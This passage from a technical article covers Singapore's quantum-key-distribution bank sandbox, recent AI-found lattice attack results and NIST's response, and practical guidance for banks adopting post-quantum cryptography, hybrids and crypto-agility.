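MAS and each bank had a rack containing a QKD device and a server that stored keys. A program at one end got a key from its server, used it to encrypt a settlement file and sent the file. The program at the other end got the same key from its own server and decrypted the file. Ivezic says the participants used test data.

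They also simulated eavesdropping and disconnected the fibre. During an outage, the system drew on stored keys. According to Fintech News Singapore, the supply was 6.75 million 256-bit keys a day, and the stored keys could sustain encrypted operations for up to two and a half months. A link that changed its keys more often would use them up sooner.

Some tests used a one-time pad, which encrypts data with a key of the same length that is never reused. No computer can break this if the key is random and stays secret. But a day's supply of 6.75 million keys amounts to 216 megabytes, so encrypting a one-gigabyte file would use more than four days' supply. Other tests added ML-DSA signatures, or combined QKD with two PQC methods, ML-KEM and Classic McEliece, in one private network connection.

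MAS concluded that QKD could strengthen links such as those between data centres. It also called for security standards for trusted nodes and for equipment from different suppliers to work together, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Industry Partners Publish Technical Report* (2025). Singapore has since begun to address standards through IMDA's reference specification, *Secure Deployment of Quantum Key Distribution Networks* (2026), issued in July.

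The sandbox used one joint solution from SPTel and SpeQtral, so it couldn't test whether rival products work together. Both companies also operate Singapore's national quantum-safe network and would gain if banks adopted QKD. MAS's announcement gives no costs, and SPTel's *Technical Report on Proof-of-Concept Sandbox* (2025) is available only on request.

Ivezic, who has worked with MAS, argues that MAS is treating the NSA's objections to QKD as a list of problems to solve. Working on those problems is a good reason for a regulator to run a trial, but a bank with a deadline and few spare engineers should adopt PQC first. It could then add QKD to a fixed link that carries long-lived secrets, such as the nightly copying of identity documents to a backup site. In SpeQtral's *MAS and Industry Partners Publish Technical Report on Proof-of-Concept Sandbox* (2025), HSBC similarly described QKD as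 extra security for the places where it matters most.

### What neither trial tested

The two trials covered emails among six users and files sent between MAS and four banks. Their reported results don't cover live payments at full volume, chip cards or customers' apps. MAS's deadline also depends on moving many institutions on a shared payment system from old signatures to new ones, and then switching off the old encryption, but neither trial tested either step.

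A useful next trial would replay a busy day's payments on a copy of FAST, with ML-DSA signatures on every message and software from at least two suppliers. It could measure the delay at peak load and count rejected messages, then repeat the test with the old signatures disabled.

### What the November lattice results change

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices that one of its internal models had found. The most important is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Cryptographers had expected the work needed to solve them to grow roughly exponentially with the problem size, n. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 increases the work from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹². If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, a simple example of quasi-polynomial growth, the same change increases the work only from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸¹.

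Those figures illustrate the rate of growth, not the actual amount of computation, which is enormous. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel found that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions.

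The speed-up comes from increasing n, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks of that size. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for using unstructured lattices.

The panel nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", Matishak and Martin reported. NIST had already assessed these results when it reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December. It told organisations to move their high-risk and critical systems first, and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI tools improve.

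Two days before NIST's statement, Ryan had advised organisations planning to adopt these methods to watch for guidance, and warned that a rushed change could expose data. That warning still applies, but waiting for certainty about lattices would be a mistake because, as CIRG points out, the new attack needs far more quantum computing power than it would take to break the systems banks use now.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA therefore remain the sensible choices, but the results strengthen the case for a larger safety margin. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. For key exchange, moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds only 864 bytes to a connection. Moving from ML-DSA-65 to ML-DSA-87 adds 1,318 bytes to every signature, which may be harder for a payment system to accommodate.

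### Hybrids

A hybrid uses two methods together so that an attacker has to break both. The most widely available hybrid for web connections combines ML-KEM-768 with X25519, an elliptic-curve method. X25519 adds just 64 bytes and protects the connection if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer could break X25519.

The X25519 half of this hybrid may also be weaker than it looks against ordinary computers, and could fail early too if Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves. He still recommends the hybrid because it is ready to use. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, gives a reason to be cautious about Valsorda's inference: the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each broad family.

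The panel encourages hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics. The private network connection in MAS's sandbox did this, since Classic McEliece doesn't use lattices. The main drawback of any hybrid is complexity, because the bank has two methods to configure and patch. If one of them is RSA or an elliptic-curve method, the bank will also have to remove it later.

Hybrid signatures protect a payment only if the recipient requires both signatures to be valid. If either one is enough, an attacker can forge the weaker one. Where a system can't use ML-DSA yet, the NSA suggests RSA-3072 or the elliptic curve P-384 as a stopgap. CSA's handbook advises against both, so a bank should record any use of them as a temporary exception.

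### Standards built on other mathematics

A bank can also prepare an alternative in case structured lattices fail. FN-DSA relies on structured lattices too, so it wouldn't protect against that failure, although its small signatures, which start at 666 bytes, make it attractive for payments. The table gives the approximate sizes, in bytes, of the smallest versions of four methods that don't use structured lattices.

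| Method | Basis | Public key | Encrypted secret or signature | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic McEliece | Error-correcting codes | 261,120 | 96 | Fixed links that can store the public key |
| HQC | Error-correcting codes | 2,200 | 4,400 | Backup for ML-KEM |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattices | 9,600 | 9,700 | Links with long-lived secrets |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions, which make digital fingerprints | 32 | 7,856 | Software and firmware updates |

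SLH-DSA has been a NIST standard since August 2024. It signs slowly, which matters little for a cash machine's firmware but makes it a poor choice for signing millions of payments. NIST chose HQC in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM. Fewer suppliers support Classic McEliece or FrodoKEM, so a bank using either would pay more for testing and have less choice of equipment. CIRG wants NIST and other standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

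### Designing systems so that algorithms can change

Crypto-agility reduces the work of replacing an algorithm that turns out to be a poor choice. If 60 of a bank's applications each contain their own RSA code, replacing it takes 60 separate programming jobs. If the applications all use one central signing service, the bank changes only that service, though it still has to test all 60 applications. Messages also need a label that identifies the algorithm and enough room for a longer signature.

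The central service costs money to build, and an outage there could stop all 60 applications. Agility can also weaken security if the bank leaves every old method available, because an attacker may be able to force a connection to use the weakest one. The bank needs a short list of permitted methods and a way to remove one everywhere. It can test this by replacing ML-KEM on a trial link and timing the work. If the change takes five months, the bank needs to do some redesigning before a real emergency.

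### Signs that a deployment has gone wrong

The easiest failure to miss is a silent fallback to elliptic curves alone, which are not quantum-safe. The opening message of a hybrid connection is nearly 1,200 bytes longer than before and may no longer fit into one network packet, so an old firewall may block it. Some software then tries again without the quantum-safe algorithm, and nobody reports a problem because the connection works.

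The bank therefore has to record which method each connection used, as well as which methods its servers support. Suppose every server supports the hybrid, but only 9,300 of 10,000 connections used it. The other 700 might all come from one branch with an old firewall. A few deliberate tests can find other faults:

| Possible fault | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The server still accepts old encryption | Connect with software that offers only elliptic curves | The server refuses |
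| The recipient accepts either signature | Send a valid RSA signature with a damaged ML-DSA one | The recipient rejects the message |
| A system cuts off long signatures | Send the largest permitted message through every partner | The signature arrives intact |
| A QKD link fails unnoticed | Disconnect the fibre | An alarm sounds, and stored keys or PQC take over |

For signatures, the bank also has to check which old keys its systems still trust. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only once all vulnerable keys are no longer trusted. A bank could install ML-DSA everywhere and still accept a forged software update because its systems trusted one forgotten RSA certificate.

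In the email trial, the plugin stopped and warned the sender if it had no certificate for the recipient. A payment system can't always do the same, because refusing a connection may leave a customer unable to pay. During the changeover, a bank can allow the old method for named partners, raise an alert each time a connection uses it, and set a date after which the server will refuse it.
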